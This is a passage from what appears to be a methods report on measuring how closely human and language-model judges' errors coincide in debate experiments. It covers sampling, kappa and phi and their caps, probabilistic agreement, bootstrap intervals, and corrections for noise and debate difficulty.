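Adding debates improves the estimate of overlap across the whole set, while adding people per debate shows whether a particular debate misleads most readers or only a few. Later corrections for noisy human verdicts require measuring how well one person's errors predict another's, which is impossible with one person per debate, even though that design looks most efficient in the table. A sensible compromise is to have two or three people judge every debate and perhaps 20 judge a small random subset.

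The number of transcripts can overstate the amount of evidence. Liu and colleagues' 68 debates came from four stories, and an oddity in one story could affect 17 of them. In the first NYU pilot, both mistaken debate verdicts were on the same question. Debates on new stories and questions therefore add more evidence than further debates on the same ones.

### Oversampling hard debates

Researchers can collect more errors from the same number of debates by choosing more of the ones that people find hard. Suppose they use a pilot to sort 2,000 debates into 400 hard ones, of which people misjudge 40%, and 1,600 easy ones, of which people misjudge 5%. The overall error rate is 12%, so a random sample of 200 debates would yield about 24 errors. A sample of 100 hard and 100 easy debates would yield about 45.

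The raw error rate in that sample is 22.5%, which overstates the rate in the full set because hard debates are overrepresented. The researcher corrects this by weighting each debate by the number of debates it represents, which is 4 for each hard debate (400/100) and 16 for each easy one (1,600/100). The 40 hard errors then count as 160 and the 5 easy errors as 80, for a total of 240 errors in 2,000 debates, or 12%. The same weights apply to the count of shared errors. A third of the weighted errors come from only five verdicts, so the sample should include enough easy debates.

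Researchers may sort the debates into groups using anything they know before collecting the main human verdicts, including whether a model judged them correctly. But every debate must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, since weighting can't make up for leaving out a whole group.

### Selection mistakes

A study comparing human and model errors should not keep only debates that fooled a model, because this removes arguments that mislead people but no model. Liu and colleagues filtered their debates this way, keeping a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of their six models towards the manipulated side and moved none away.

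Dropping invalid model replies can do similar damage. A model may refuse to choose, or give an answer the software cannot read, more often on long or confusing debates. Suppose people misjudge 24 of 200 debates, and the model gives invalid replies on 10 debates, including 4 of those 24. Dropping the 10 debates discards a sixth of the human errors. The researcher should decide in advance how often to retry, record the invalid replies, and report the result both with them counted as errors and with them excluded.

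How the human judges are chosen also affects the result. Khan and colleagues selected their judges partly by how well they agreed with one another. This avoided using the correct answers to select them, but it probably made the remaining judges more alike than people in general, which would raise the human ceiling. Liu and colleagues excluded participants who failed a check on the story or read faster than 400 words a minute. Such exclusions remove careless verdicts, including some mistakes that a hurried supervisor would make.

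### What to publish for each debate

Averages are not enough for anyone who wants to recalculate the overlap. When Klein and colleagues re-examined Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares vision models with people and brains, they had to estimate the uncertainty indirectly because nobody had stored the models' answers to individual images. For each debate, a study should publish:

- the exact transcript, the question, both answers, the correct answer and the story or source it came from
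- the speaking order, the debater models and their prompts, and any planted manipulation with the side that received it
- the debate's chance of selection and its weight
- every human verdict, with an anonymous code for the person, the order that person saw, the confidence before and after the debate, the reading time and the reason for any exclusion
- every model verdict, with the model version, prompt, settings, order, confidence before and after the debate, and the raw reply, including invalid ones
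- any questions put to the debaters, and who asked them

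## Calculating how far the errors coincide

Suppose a human judge and a model judge have each given verdicts on the same 200 debates, with these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human right | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Human wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Both judges are 80% accurate. If their errors were independent, they would share about 8, but they share 20. Researchers can express that excess in several ways, and the resulting figures differ widely because each measures something different.

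### κ and φ

The two records match on 160 debates: 140 that both judges got right and 20 that both got wrong. Observed agreement is therefore 0.80. Chance agreement is the level that independent errors would produce, which is the probability that both judges are right plus the probability that both are wrong:

chance agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Error consistency (κ) takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the gap between chance and perfect agreement:

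κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

The measure of shared errors is 0 when the judges' errors are independent, 1 when the judges fail on exactly the same debates, and negative when they share fewer errors than chance would produce.

The table looks like what Klein and colleagues' copying simulation would produce if the model copied the human's result, right or wrong, in 37.5% of the debates and judged the rest independently. Copying would then account for 15 of the shared errors and coincidence for the other 5. A common cause, such as a weak speech by the honest debater, can produce the same pattern even though the model copied nothing.

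Error correlation (φ) is the ordinary correlation between the two records, with each error written as 1 and each correct verdict as 0. From the four counts:

φ = (140 × 20 − 20 × 20) / √(160 × 40 × 160 × 40) = 2,400 / 6,400 = 0.375

κ and φ are equal here because the judges have the same error rate. If the error rates differ, κ is closer to zero than φ. With the error rates fixed, one is a constant multiple of the other, a relationship set out in *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024). The choice between them therefore matters little. κ is more common in comparisons of people with machines, and φ goes directly into the formula for residual human error.

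### Conditional error rates and the odds ratio

Conditional error rates are easier to interpret. On the 40 debates that the model got wrong, the human was wrong on 20, a rate of 0.50. On the 160 that the model got right, the human was also wrong on 20, a rate of 0.125, which is the residual human error. The human errs on 20% of debates overall, so learning that the model failed raises the estimated chance of human error to 50%, and learning that it succeeded lowers it to 12.5%. The difference between the two rates is 0.375, the same as φ, as is always the case when the judges have equal error rates.

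We can also calculate the share of the human's errors that the model made too. Here that is also 20 of 40, but only because both judges made 40 errors. The two shares differ when one judge makes fewer errors than the other, as in the earlier example of a model with a 5% error rate.

The odds ratio compares the odds of a human error in the same two groups of debates. When the model was wrong, the human was wrong 20 times and right 20 times, so the odds of a human error were 1 to 1. When the model was right, the odds were 20 to 140, or 1 to 7. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 7. A human error was four times as likely when the model was wrong (a probability of 0.50 against 0.125), not seven times, because the odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities.

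An odds ratio can stay the same while κ changes with accuracy. Two judges who are each 95% accurate, with an odds ratio of 7, would have a κ of only about 0.19. The odds ratio therefore helps when comparing studies whose judges differ in accuracy, but it gives little information about how often people fail. It also becomes infinite if the model never errs alone, because the calculation then divides by zero.

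| Figure | Value | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.85 | How often are both judges right or both wrong? |
| Chance agreement | 0.68 | | How often would that happen with independent errors? |
| κ | 0.375 | 0.22 to 0.53 | How far does agreement go from chance towards perfect? |
| φ | 0.375 | 0.22 to 0.53 | How strongly do the two error records correlate? |
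| Odds ratio | 7 | 3.2 to 15 | How much higher are the odds of a human error when the model is wrong? |
| Human error when the model is wrong | 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.65 | How often does a model failure point to a human failure? |
| Human error when the model is right | 0.125 | 0.08 to 0.19 | How often do people fail where the model succeeds? |

These intervals assume that the 200 debates are unrelated. None of the figures accounts for noise in the human verdicts or for debates that are hard for all judges, both of which need separate corrections.

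### The commonest mistake: kappa on the verdicts

Cohen's kappa is a general measure of agreement, and most statistical software calculates it from whatever labels the user supplies. The most common mistake is to supply the answers the judges chose instead of whether those answers were right.

Suppose answer A is correct in half of the 200 debates and answer B in the other half, and both judges do equally well on each. They then both choose A in 80 debates, both choose B in 80, and differ in 40. Observed agreement is still 0.80. Chance agreement, however, is now only 0.50, because each judge chooses each answer half the time:

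kappa on verdicts = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

This kappa on the verdicts is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks next to 0.375. It would be 0.36 even if the errors were wholly independent, because the calculation doesn't remove the agreement that comes from both judges being mostly right. With balanced answers and independent errors, kappa for judges with accuracies p and q is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so two judges who are each 95% accurate would reach 0.81 with no excess of shared errors.

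*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares verdicts from people and three language models on the same 40 items. In one setting, people were 84% accurate. When the models answered without reasoning first, they averaged 55% accuracy, and their average kappa with the human verdicts was 0.065. When they reasoned first, accuracy rose to 85% and kappa to 0.481. If the correct verdicts are balanced, independent errors would give a kappa of 0.07 without reasoning and 0.47 with it, so higher accuracy, rather than more human-like errors, explains nearly all of the rise. In another setting, the observed kappa was 0.50 and the formula gives 0.43. With only 40 items, that gap could easily be due to chance.

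Kappa calculated on labels suits tasks in which people's labels are the standard. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, uses it to rank 54 model judges and compares them with the average kappa of 0.801 between human annotators. But when debates have known answers, a researcher measuring shared failures has to mark each verdict right or wrong before calculating kappa.

### Where error consistency comes from

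Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020 to find out whether image-recognition networks see the way people do. They drew on "molecular psychophysics", David Green's 1960s programme for predicting a person's response to each stimulus instead of an average over many. They argued that the same pictures should be hard for two systems that use the same strategy.

In one of their experiments, ten people and several networks sorted 1,280 pictures into 16 categories. Each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and an answer counted as correct if it named the shape. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

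The low κ values for people and networks are weaker evidence than they seem about which pictures each gets wrong. People were right on about 78% of these pictures and ResNet-50 on 18%, and with accuracies so far apart, κ could not have exceeded about 0.12, however the errors fell. The networks did differ from people, since they relied mainly on texture where people relied on shape, but the gap in accuracy had already shown that difference.

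### Unequal accuracy caps κ and φ

Two judges can match on every debate only if they make the same number of errors. If one is right on 80% of debates and the other on 90%, they differ on at least 10%, so observed agreement cannot exceed 0.90. Chance agreement for this pair is 0.74, so κ is at most (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.62.

φ has a cap too, for which *Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019) gives a derivation. With a human error rate h and a smaller model error rate m:

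maximum φ = √(m(1 − h) / (h(1 − m)))

If the model makes more errors than the human, h and m change places. The next table shows both caps for a human judge who is 80% accurate.

| Model's accuracy | Maximum κ | Maximum φ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The gap between the accuracies gives a quick upper limit on κ. If they differ by d, κ cannot exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²), which is 0.80 for a gap of 0.1. κ can reach this limit only if one accuracy is as far above 50% as the other is below it, so the actual maximum is usually lower, as with the 0.62 in the table.

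Gaps of this size occur in real debate studies. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people chose correctly 57.6% of the time after reading debates, and GPT-5.2 did so 90.4% of the time. With those accuracies, κ could be at most about 0.25 and φ at most about 0.38, even if people failed on every debate that the model failed on. Without the accuracies, a reader would probably take a κ of 0.2 for weak overlap, even though it could not be much higher.

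If one judge makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other judge does, and φ is undefined. When a model is very accurate, a κ near 0 may mean only that the model made too few errors to compare.

#### Whether to correct for the cap

One remedy is to divide κ by its maximum. Jacob Cohen, who devised kappa, recommended this when describing the strength of agreement in words, but researchers seem to have largely forgotten his advice, according to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022). When the overlap is greater than chance, dividing φ by its maximum gives the same result, known as Cole's coefficient.

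Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, argue for measures without a cap. In their view, φ measures how close two events are to being the same event, not how strongly one depends on the other. Their example is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died (1%) and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died (12%), yet φ is only 0.23. There were far fewer deaths than unvaccinated patients, so φ could not have passed 0.28 even if everyone who died had been unvaccinated. Cole's coefficient is 0.83, and Yule's Q, which rescales the odds ratio to run from −1 to 1, is 0.86.

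A researcher who wants a model to stand in for a human judge may need the two to make nearly the same errors. Suppose that, in 200 debates, a model makes 10 errors and a human makes 40, including all 10 of the model's. κ is 0.35 and Cole's coefficient is 1. Cole's coefficient correctly shows that the human shares all the model's errors, but it does not account for the 30 human errors that the model does not reproduce, whereas the low κ does. Researchers should therefore report the cap beside the unadjusted values of κ and φ.

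Klein and colleagues suggest avoiding part of the problem by choosing items on which people are right half the time. κ then equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy, but the cap remains, so a model that is right 90% of the time could have copied at most 20% of the results on such items. The advice suits pictures with 16 possible labels, where 50% is far above guessing. In a two-answer debate, guessing would score 50%. A researcher would need to mix debates that most people judge correctly with debates that mislead most people, because debates on which everyone guesses would be no use.

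Models can now be either more or less accurate than people. The networks of 2020 were far less accurate than people on altered pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) still uses error consistency to compare models with people, but finds that the best models match or outperform the best human observers.

### What confidence adds

The table of verdicts doesn't show how close each decision was. If a human judge puts 49% on the correct answer and a model judge puts 51% on it, the table records an error only for the human, even though their judgments were almost identical. It also records the same result for two judges who choose correctly with 99% and 51% confidence.

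Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend error consistency to use these probabilities. They call the measure Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, and designed it for comparing language models with one another. For a two-answer debate, let p and q be the probabilities that the two judges give to the correct answer. If each judge drew a verdict at random according to those probabilities, the verdicts would match with probability:

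pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

CAPA replaces observed agreement with the average of this value over all the debates. It calculates chance agreement by putting each judge's average probability into the same expression, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for κ. When the judges give only verdicts and there are two possible answers, CAPA is the same as error consistency.

An example in Goel and colleagues' appendix shows how κ and CAPA differ. One judge assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 to the correct answers to two questions, and the other assigns 0.7 and 0.4. Both are right on the first question and wrong on the second, so κ is 1. For CAPA, the observed agreement is 0.61 and the chance agreement about 0.51, which gives a score of 0.21.

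CAPA falls when judges are unsure, even if they are unsure about the same things. Imagine two judges who always report identical probabilities and are right on 80% of debates. If they put 99% on whichever answer they choose, their CAPA is 0.94. If they put 70% on it, their CAPA is 0.11. Goel and colleagues accept this as a way of capturing agreement more precisely, but it complicates comparisons between people and models. In debate experiments, human judges have been underconfident and model judges overconfident, so a low score might reflect differences in how they report confidence.

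The plain correlation between the two judges' probabilities for the correct answer equals 1 when the judges are identical, however confident they are, and it still distinguishes a near guess from a firm mistake. Similarly, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) subtracted a human rating of each job applicant from each model's rating, then correlated these differences across models.

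All of these calculations need actual probabilities, but Carro and colleagues asked judges to rate their confidence from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). A judge who picks an answer with confidence 0 is presumably guessing, which means a probability of 50%, but nobody can say exactly what probability a confidence of 60 represents. Researchers with only such ratings can still compare the debates on which both judges were confidently wrong with those on which either was close to guessing.

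### Agreement when both judges are wrong

Kim and colleagues' main measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They applied it to 71 models on a set of four-option questions. Models choosing among the three wrong options at random would agree one third of the time. The real models agreed about 60% of the time, which is good evidence that something leads them to the same mistakes.

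In a two-answer debate, the rate at which two judges who are both wrong choose the same answer is always 1, because there is only one wrong answer. Random choice among the wrong answers to a question with k options gives a rate of 1/(k − 1), which is also 1 when k is 2, so a figure of 100% agreement on errors would look impressive in a debate study but contain no information.

The measure would work if judges chose among three or more answers, each with a debater to defend it. Researchers who keep the two-answer format can get related information by asking judges which argument persuaded them.

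### Intervals from resampling debates

In the example, κ could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.22 to 0.53, so the study rules out independent errors but leaves the strength of the overlap quite uncertain. Geirhos and colleagues warn that Cohen's original formula for such intervals was wrong and that many publications still use it. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which needs no special formula:

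1. Draw 200 debates at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and keep each debate's human and model verdicts together.
2. Recalculate every figure on the new set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Taking the middle 95% directly is called the percentile method. In a large comparison of interval methods, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found it the most robust across settings and the "basic" bootstrap almost always the least reliable.

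The interval for κ should come from resampling whole debates, each with all its verdicts, rather than single verdicts. Suppose five people judge each of the 200 debates and the researcher treats the 1,000 human verdicts as separate comparisons with the model. If κ were still 0.375, its interval would appear to shrink to about 0.30 to 0.45. But the model has still read only 200 debates, and each of its 40 errors is now counted five times. If all five people always agree, the extra verdicts add no information and the true interval is still 0.22 to 0.53. Resampling whole debates gives the right width in this case and also when the people agree less often.

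If several debates come from the same story or question, the researcher should resample whole stories or questions, not individual debates. This needs a fair number of stories, because four give only 35 distinct resamples, too few for a trustworthy interval.

Rare errors also distort resampled values of κ. If a model makes 3 errors in 200 debates, about 5% of the resamples will contain none of them, and κ in those resamples is automatically 0. These zeros pull the results down, and drawing more resamples does not fix this.

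To test whether the overlap could be due to chance, Klein and colleagues simulate pairs of independent judges about as accurate as the real ones and count how often κ is at least as far from 0 as the observed value. For two judges who are 80% accurate on 200 debates, κ would fall between about −0.14 and 0.14 in 95% of simulations. A value of 0.375 is well outside that range.

Showing that one model resembles people more than another is harder. When Klein and colleagues added intervals to the Brain-Score ranking of vision models, one model stood out, but any of the top ten could have been second. A researcher comparing two model judges should calculate both κ values on each resample and report an interval for their difference. This accounts for both models being compared with the same human verdicts on the same debates.

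### The minimum to report

Readers can recalculate most of the measures above from the four counts, so those matter more than the choice of statistic. A study of shared errors should report at least:

- the four counts (both right, only the human wrong, only the model wrong, both wrong), with weighted counts as well if the sample includes extra hard debates
- both accuracies
- κ and φ, calculated on right-or-wrong records, each with its maximum for those accuracies
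- the human error rate when the model is wrong and when it is right, and the share of human errors that the model also made
- a 95% interval for each of these figures, from resampling debates or stories, with the number of each

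## Allowing for human disagreement and for hard debates

The error correlation (φ) between a person and a model may be low simply because people differ from one another, or high because some debates are hard for any judge. Researchers should always allow for human disagreement, but whether they should also remove the effect of difficulty depends on the claim they want to support.

### The human ceiling

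Even a φ as low as 0.15 between a model's errors and one human judge's errors may be close to the φ between two people's errors. To find out, a researcher has two people judge every debate and calculates φ between their errors, which is called the human ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.25, the model's φ is 60% of it.

The ceiling is low when verdicts depend on things outside the transcript, such as a judge skipping a sentence or knowing a fact that the others don't. It also depends on which debates are judged. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the general point that a reliability figure depends on the items as well as the judge. A set of equally difficult debates will usually have a lower ceiling than a mix of easy and hard ones, so researchers have to measure the ceiling on the same debates that the model judges.

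Reading order can artificially raise the ceiling. People may make more mistakes towards the end of a session, so if they all read the debates in the same order, their errors will cluster on the same late debates. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order separately for each participant.

A low ceiling can also arise because each person is inconsistent, or because people are consistent but differ from one another. Vision researchers separate these causes by showing each observer the same trials twice. White and Burge (2025), in *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, had three observers judge 5,000 trials twice in each of two experiments on depth perception. With debates, people may remember their first verdict, so a second verdict is weaker evidence of consistency. An ordinary debate study therefore can't show whether the model matches everyone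 poorly or matches some people well and others badly.

### Correcting for noisy verdicts

The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for noise in 1904. Applied to debates, it is:

corrected correlation = human-model φ / √(human-human φ × model-model φ)

We compute the model-model φ from two runs of the model on the same debates. If this φ is 0.81 and the human-human φ is 0.25, the human-model φ of 0.15 becomes 0.15 / √(0.25 × 0.81) = 0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33.

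The corrected figure of 0.33 is the correlation between two error rates across debates. A debate's human error rate is the share of all people who would misjudge it, and its model error rate is the share of runs in which the model would. If judges read independently, their errors coincide more often than chance only because these rates vary from debate to debate. The correlation measures how closely the debates that mislead many people match those that often mislead the model, after removing the random variation in individual verdicts.

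A model could in principle exceed the human ceiling. With a human-human φ of 0.25, a perfectly consistent model could reach √0.25 = 0.5 with a single person, because only the person's record would contain noise. In practice it would probably fall short, because a model that always repeats its verdict has an error rate of either 0 or 100% on each debate, while human error rates vary gradually. If the human rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the corrected correlation for such a model could not exceed 0.87.

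Averaging several people's verdicts also reduces the noise. If the φ between two people is r, the average of k people has this reliability:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.25 and five people, that is 1.25 / 2 = 0.625, which is the correlation we would expect between the average error rates of two separate groups of five. The next table continues the example.

| People per debate | Reliability of their average | Expected correlation with the model |
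|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The model is the same in every row, so uncorrected correlations are not comparable between studies that average different numbers of people. The correction gives 0.33 in every row if the researcher uses the reliability from that row. Combining the correlation for five people with the reliability of one person would wrongly give 0.53.

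The model-model φ depends on what the researcher changes between runs. At temperature 0, repeating the prompt will give a value close to 1, but rewording it may produce different errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models asked to estimate unknown quantities. Some models' runs used different versions of the prompt, and in six models differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the variation in error. Repeating a single prompt would have missed this. A researcher should vary the wording between runs to draw a conclusion about the model in general, but can use a single prompt if the conclusion is only about that prompt.

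### When the correction is unstable

Dividing by a small, uncertain number gives a very uncertain result. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated psychological experiments with realistic noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% of them were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

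Debate studies of ordinary size face the same problem. With 200 debates, each judged by two people who are wrong 20% of the time, a human-human φ of 0.25 has a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.41. Even if we knew the other two figures exactly, the corrected correlation could be from 0.26 to 0.55. The human-model φ is about as uncertain, with an interval of roughly 0 to 0.30.

More debates would narrow all these intervals, but the estimates would still need correcting. Rouder and colleagues warn that a study with many participants and few trials for each can give high confidence in a badly biased estimate. The equivalent here is a study with many debates and one human verdict on each. It could estimate the uncorrected φ very precisely at 0.15 and give no sign that the underlying correlation is 0.33.

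The confidence interval for the corrected figure has to include the uncertainty in the ceiling. The usual formula treats the reliabilities as known, as Moss (2026) explains in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*. In some of Moss's simulations with non-normal data, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 52% to 82% of the time. Moss's formula did better, at 87% to 92%, but it is meant for published summaries and assumes normally distributed scores, and right-or-wrong records are far from normal. A researcher with the individual verdicts should resample whole debates and recalculate all three φ values each time.

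If many resamples give a human-human φ near or below zero, the data can't support a correction. The researcher should then report the uncorrected φ and the human ceiling, each with its interval. Rouder and colleagues also tried hierarchical models, which estimate the noise and the underlying correlation together. The resulting estimates were also imprecise, but the models represented that imprecision more accurately.

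### Comparing a model with one person or with a panel

*More Accurate, Less Human* tested how 45 vision models group what they see. In one task, the models and ten people identified objects from 80 black silhouettes, choosing among 16 labels. For each image, the study compared the model's result with the proportion of people who were right. It also derived another way to write error consistency (κ):

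κ = 2 × Cov(m, p) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here m is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the proportion of people who are right. Their covariance is positive when the model tends to be right on the images that most people get right. The covariance is the same if we count errors instead of correct answers. In the earlier example of 200 debates with 20 shared errors, the covariance is 20/200 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.06, so κ is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, as before.

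With this formula, a researcher can calculate κ from the proportion of people who misjudged each debate, without pairing the model with each person in turn. The formula also shows that κ measures whether the model tends to misjudge the same debates as people do, whatever the reason.

Two ways of calculating the ceiling for such a comparison gave nearly the same result. The average κ over all 45 pairs of people was 0.489, and comparing each person with the average of the other nine gave 0.487. The figures are close because κ calculated from proportions is, in effect, the agreement with a randomly chosen member of the panel. A larger panel therefore doesn't raise it, even though an average is less noisy than one person.

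An ordinary correlation rises with the size of the panel, so the model and the people need comparable reference groups. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a model judge rated 168 images. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.698 with the average of the four people, while each person's had a correlation of 0.587 to 0.657 with the average of the other three. The model's larger reference group gave it an advantage of only about 0.02 at these values. It would be less fair to compare the model's kappa with the majority vote, 0.729, to the kappas between pairs of people, which were all lower. The model's kappa with individual people was 0.532 to 0.581, within the human range. These figures measure agreement on ratings, not shared errors, but measures of shared errors also need comparable reference groups.

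In the silhouette task, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those reached the human ceiling for κ. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that ceiling. The best models had κ values of 0.54 to 0.59, above the average for pairs of people but below the 0.616 that the most typical person scored against the rest of the panel.

Accuracy limits how high κ can be, although the study treats the two as free to vary independently. People named about 72% of the silhouettes correctly, so a model that named 95% correctly could not have a κ above about 0.24, even if it failed only where everyone failed. This limit may explain some of the shortfall in κ among the more accurate models.

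### Debates that are hard for everyone

Suppose the human and the model judge 100 easy debates, on which each is wrong 5% of the time, and 100 hard ones, on which each is wrong 45% of the time. Within each group, their errors are independent.

| Debates | Human errors | Model errors | Expected shared errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 easy | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 100 hard | 45 | 45 | 20.25 |
| All 200 | 50 | 50 | 20.5 |

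Each judge is wrong on a quarter of the 200 debates, so if their errors were independent across the whole set, we would expect 12.5 shared errors. The expected number is instead 20.5, which gives a φ of 0.21. φ is zero within each group, so the overall correlation comes entirely from mixing the groups.

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee explained why they might not, using what later work calls a difficulty function. As defined in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software*, it is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Two programs developed independently will then fail together with this probability:

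probability of a joint failure = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

For the debates above, that is 0.0625 + 0.04 = 0.1025, or 20.5 out of 200. Shared failures exceed the chance level whenever some debates are harder than others.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a famous experiment from that period with AI in place of human programmers. At least two of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Badly worded questions could similarly cause judges to fail together in a debate study.

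Correcting for noise does not remove the effect of difficulty and can make it look larger. In the easy-and-hard example, φ is 0.21 between a person and the model, between two people, and between two runs of the model. The corrected correlation is therefore 0.21 / √(0.21 × 0.21) = 1. This correctly shows that the same debates are hard for people and the model, but it does not show whether the same arguments mislead them.

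The kinds of mistakes judges make can help show whether they share a bias or the items were simply hard. In Kohli's study, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In 51% of the mistakes on these items, the model wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. This points to a shared bias, because items that were simply hard might produce more varied mistakes. In a two-answer debate, researchers would have to look for patterns in other features, such as which side spoke first or used more jargon.

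### How to adjust for difficulty

The simplest adjustment is to sort the debates into groups of similar difficulty, called strata, and calculate φ within each. Difficulty should be estimated from the judgments of other people or other models, or from features known in advance, such as the length of the hidden text. It should not be defined by the two verdicts being compared, because a group of debates that both judges got wrong would show perfect overlap by construction. *JudgeProfile* (2026) groups items by whether two model judges matched the reference answer, but it avoids this problem because it then compares their opinions on other attributes of the responses.

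A shuffling test shows how much overlap the strata would produce on their own:

1. Within each stratum, randomly reassign the model's right-or-wrong results among the debates.
2. Count the shared errors and recalculate φ for the whole set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and compare the real φ with the results.

Each shuffle preserves both judges' error rates in every stratum but breaks any other connection between their errors. In the example, most shuffles would give about 16 to 25 shared errors, or a φ of about 0.09 to 0.33. Thirty shared errors, with a φ of 0.47, would be more overlap than the two levels of difficulty can explain.

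Debates within a broad stratum can still differ in difficulty. If both judges had a 20% error rate on half of the "hard" debates and 70% on the other half, the average would still be 45%. Even if their errors were independent within each half, φ across the whole stratum would be about 0.25. Narrower strata reduce this problem, but they contain fewer errors, so φ becomes harder to estimate.

A regression avoids the need to choose strata by giving each debate its own difficulty. Its basic form is:

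log-odds of an error = tendency of the judge + difficulty of the debate

The log-odds scale lets the same difficulty apply to judges of different accuracy. If a debate multiplies the odds of an error by four, a judge who is normally wrong 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) will be wrong half the time, and one who is normally wrong 5% of the time (1 to 19) will be wrong about 17% of the time. After fitting the equation, the researcher can simulate verdicts from it and check whether the human judges and the model judge share more errors than they do in the simulation.

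Including a term for each debate requires verdicts from several people, and preferably several models, on each debate. With one human and one model, that term would absorb the overlap the researcher wants to measure. Adding the model's verdict as a predictor doesn't solve this, because the verdict is the same for everyone who reads the debate, so its effect can't be separated from the debate's difficulty.

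Some regressions instead treat the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. They can then include the model's verdict as a predictor of human error, but the estimate measures something different because it still includes the effect of difficulty. The random terms only account for the fact that five people's judgments of the same debate are not independent.

### Whether difficulty should be removed

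A researcher who only wants to predict where people will fail should not adjust for difficulty. In the easy-and-hard example, people are wrong on 41% of the debates that the model misjudges (20.5 of 50) and on about 20% of those it judges correctly (29.5 of 150). This difference helps the researcher decide which debates need a second human reading, even though the two judges' errors are related only through difficulty. For the same reason, the formula for residual human error uses the ordinary φ, without adjusting for difficulty or noise.

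But the prediction depends on the mix of debates. If the next set contains only hard ones, the human error rate will be 45% whether or not the model is right, so the model's verdicts won't help predict human errors. A correlation that comes from difficulty may also disappear once trained debaters make every debate hard.

The unadjusted φ overstates the evidence that people and the model share a weakness, because it also counts errors caused by a weak honest case. In the example, φ is 0.21 even though there is no connection between the rhetoric that misleads people and the rhetoric that misleads models.

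However, a debate may be hard precisely because it contains an argument that misleads both people and models. If the researcher measures difficulty by how many judges fail, adjusting for it will remove part of this shared weakness. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares the reasoning of language models across languages, met this problem when it adjusted for question difficulty. It treats the adjusted result as a lower bound because it measured difficulty using correct and incorrect answers.

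*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that models disagree with people mainly on texts that also divide people, and infers that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity. In a debate, the ambiguity might lie in the original question, or a dishonest debater might have created it. A researcher studying shared weaknesses would want to adjust for ambiguity in the question, but not for ambiguity the debater created.

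Adjusting for causes of difficulty that existed before the debate is therefore safer, such as the length of the source text, the subject, and how often judges answer the question correctly without a debate. Adjusting for other judges' success rate after the debate is a stricter test, and probably too strict. If φ remains clearly above zero even then, difficulty common to all judges is unlikely to explain it, but a drop to zero would not rule out a shared weakness.

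Overlap that remains after an adjustment may still have an ordinary cause. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After removing this trend, the models' errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. They say shared knowledge, features of the questions or errors in the answer key could explain the remaining correlation, although removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed little.

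### Decision variable correlation

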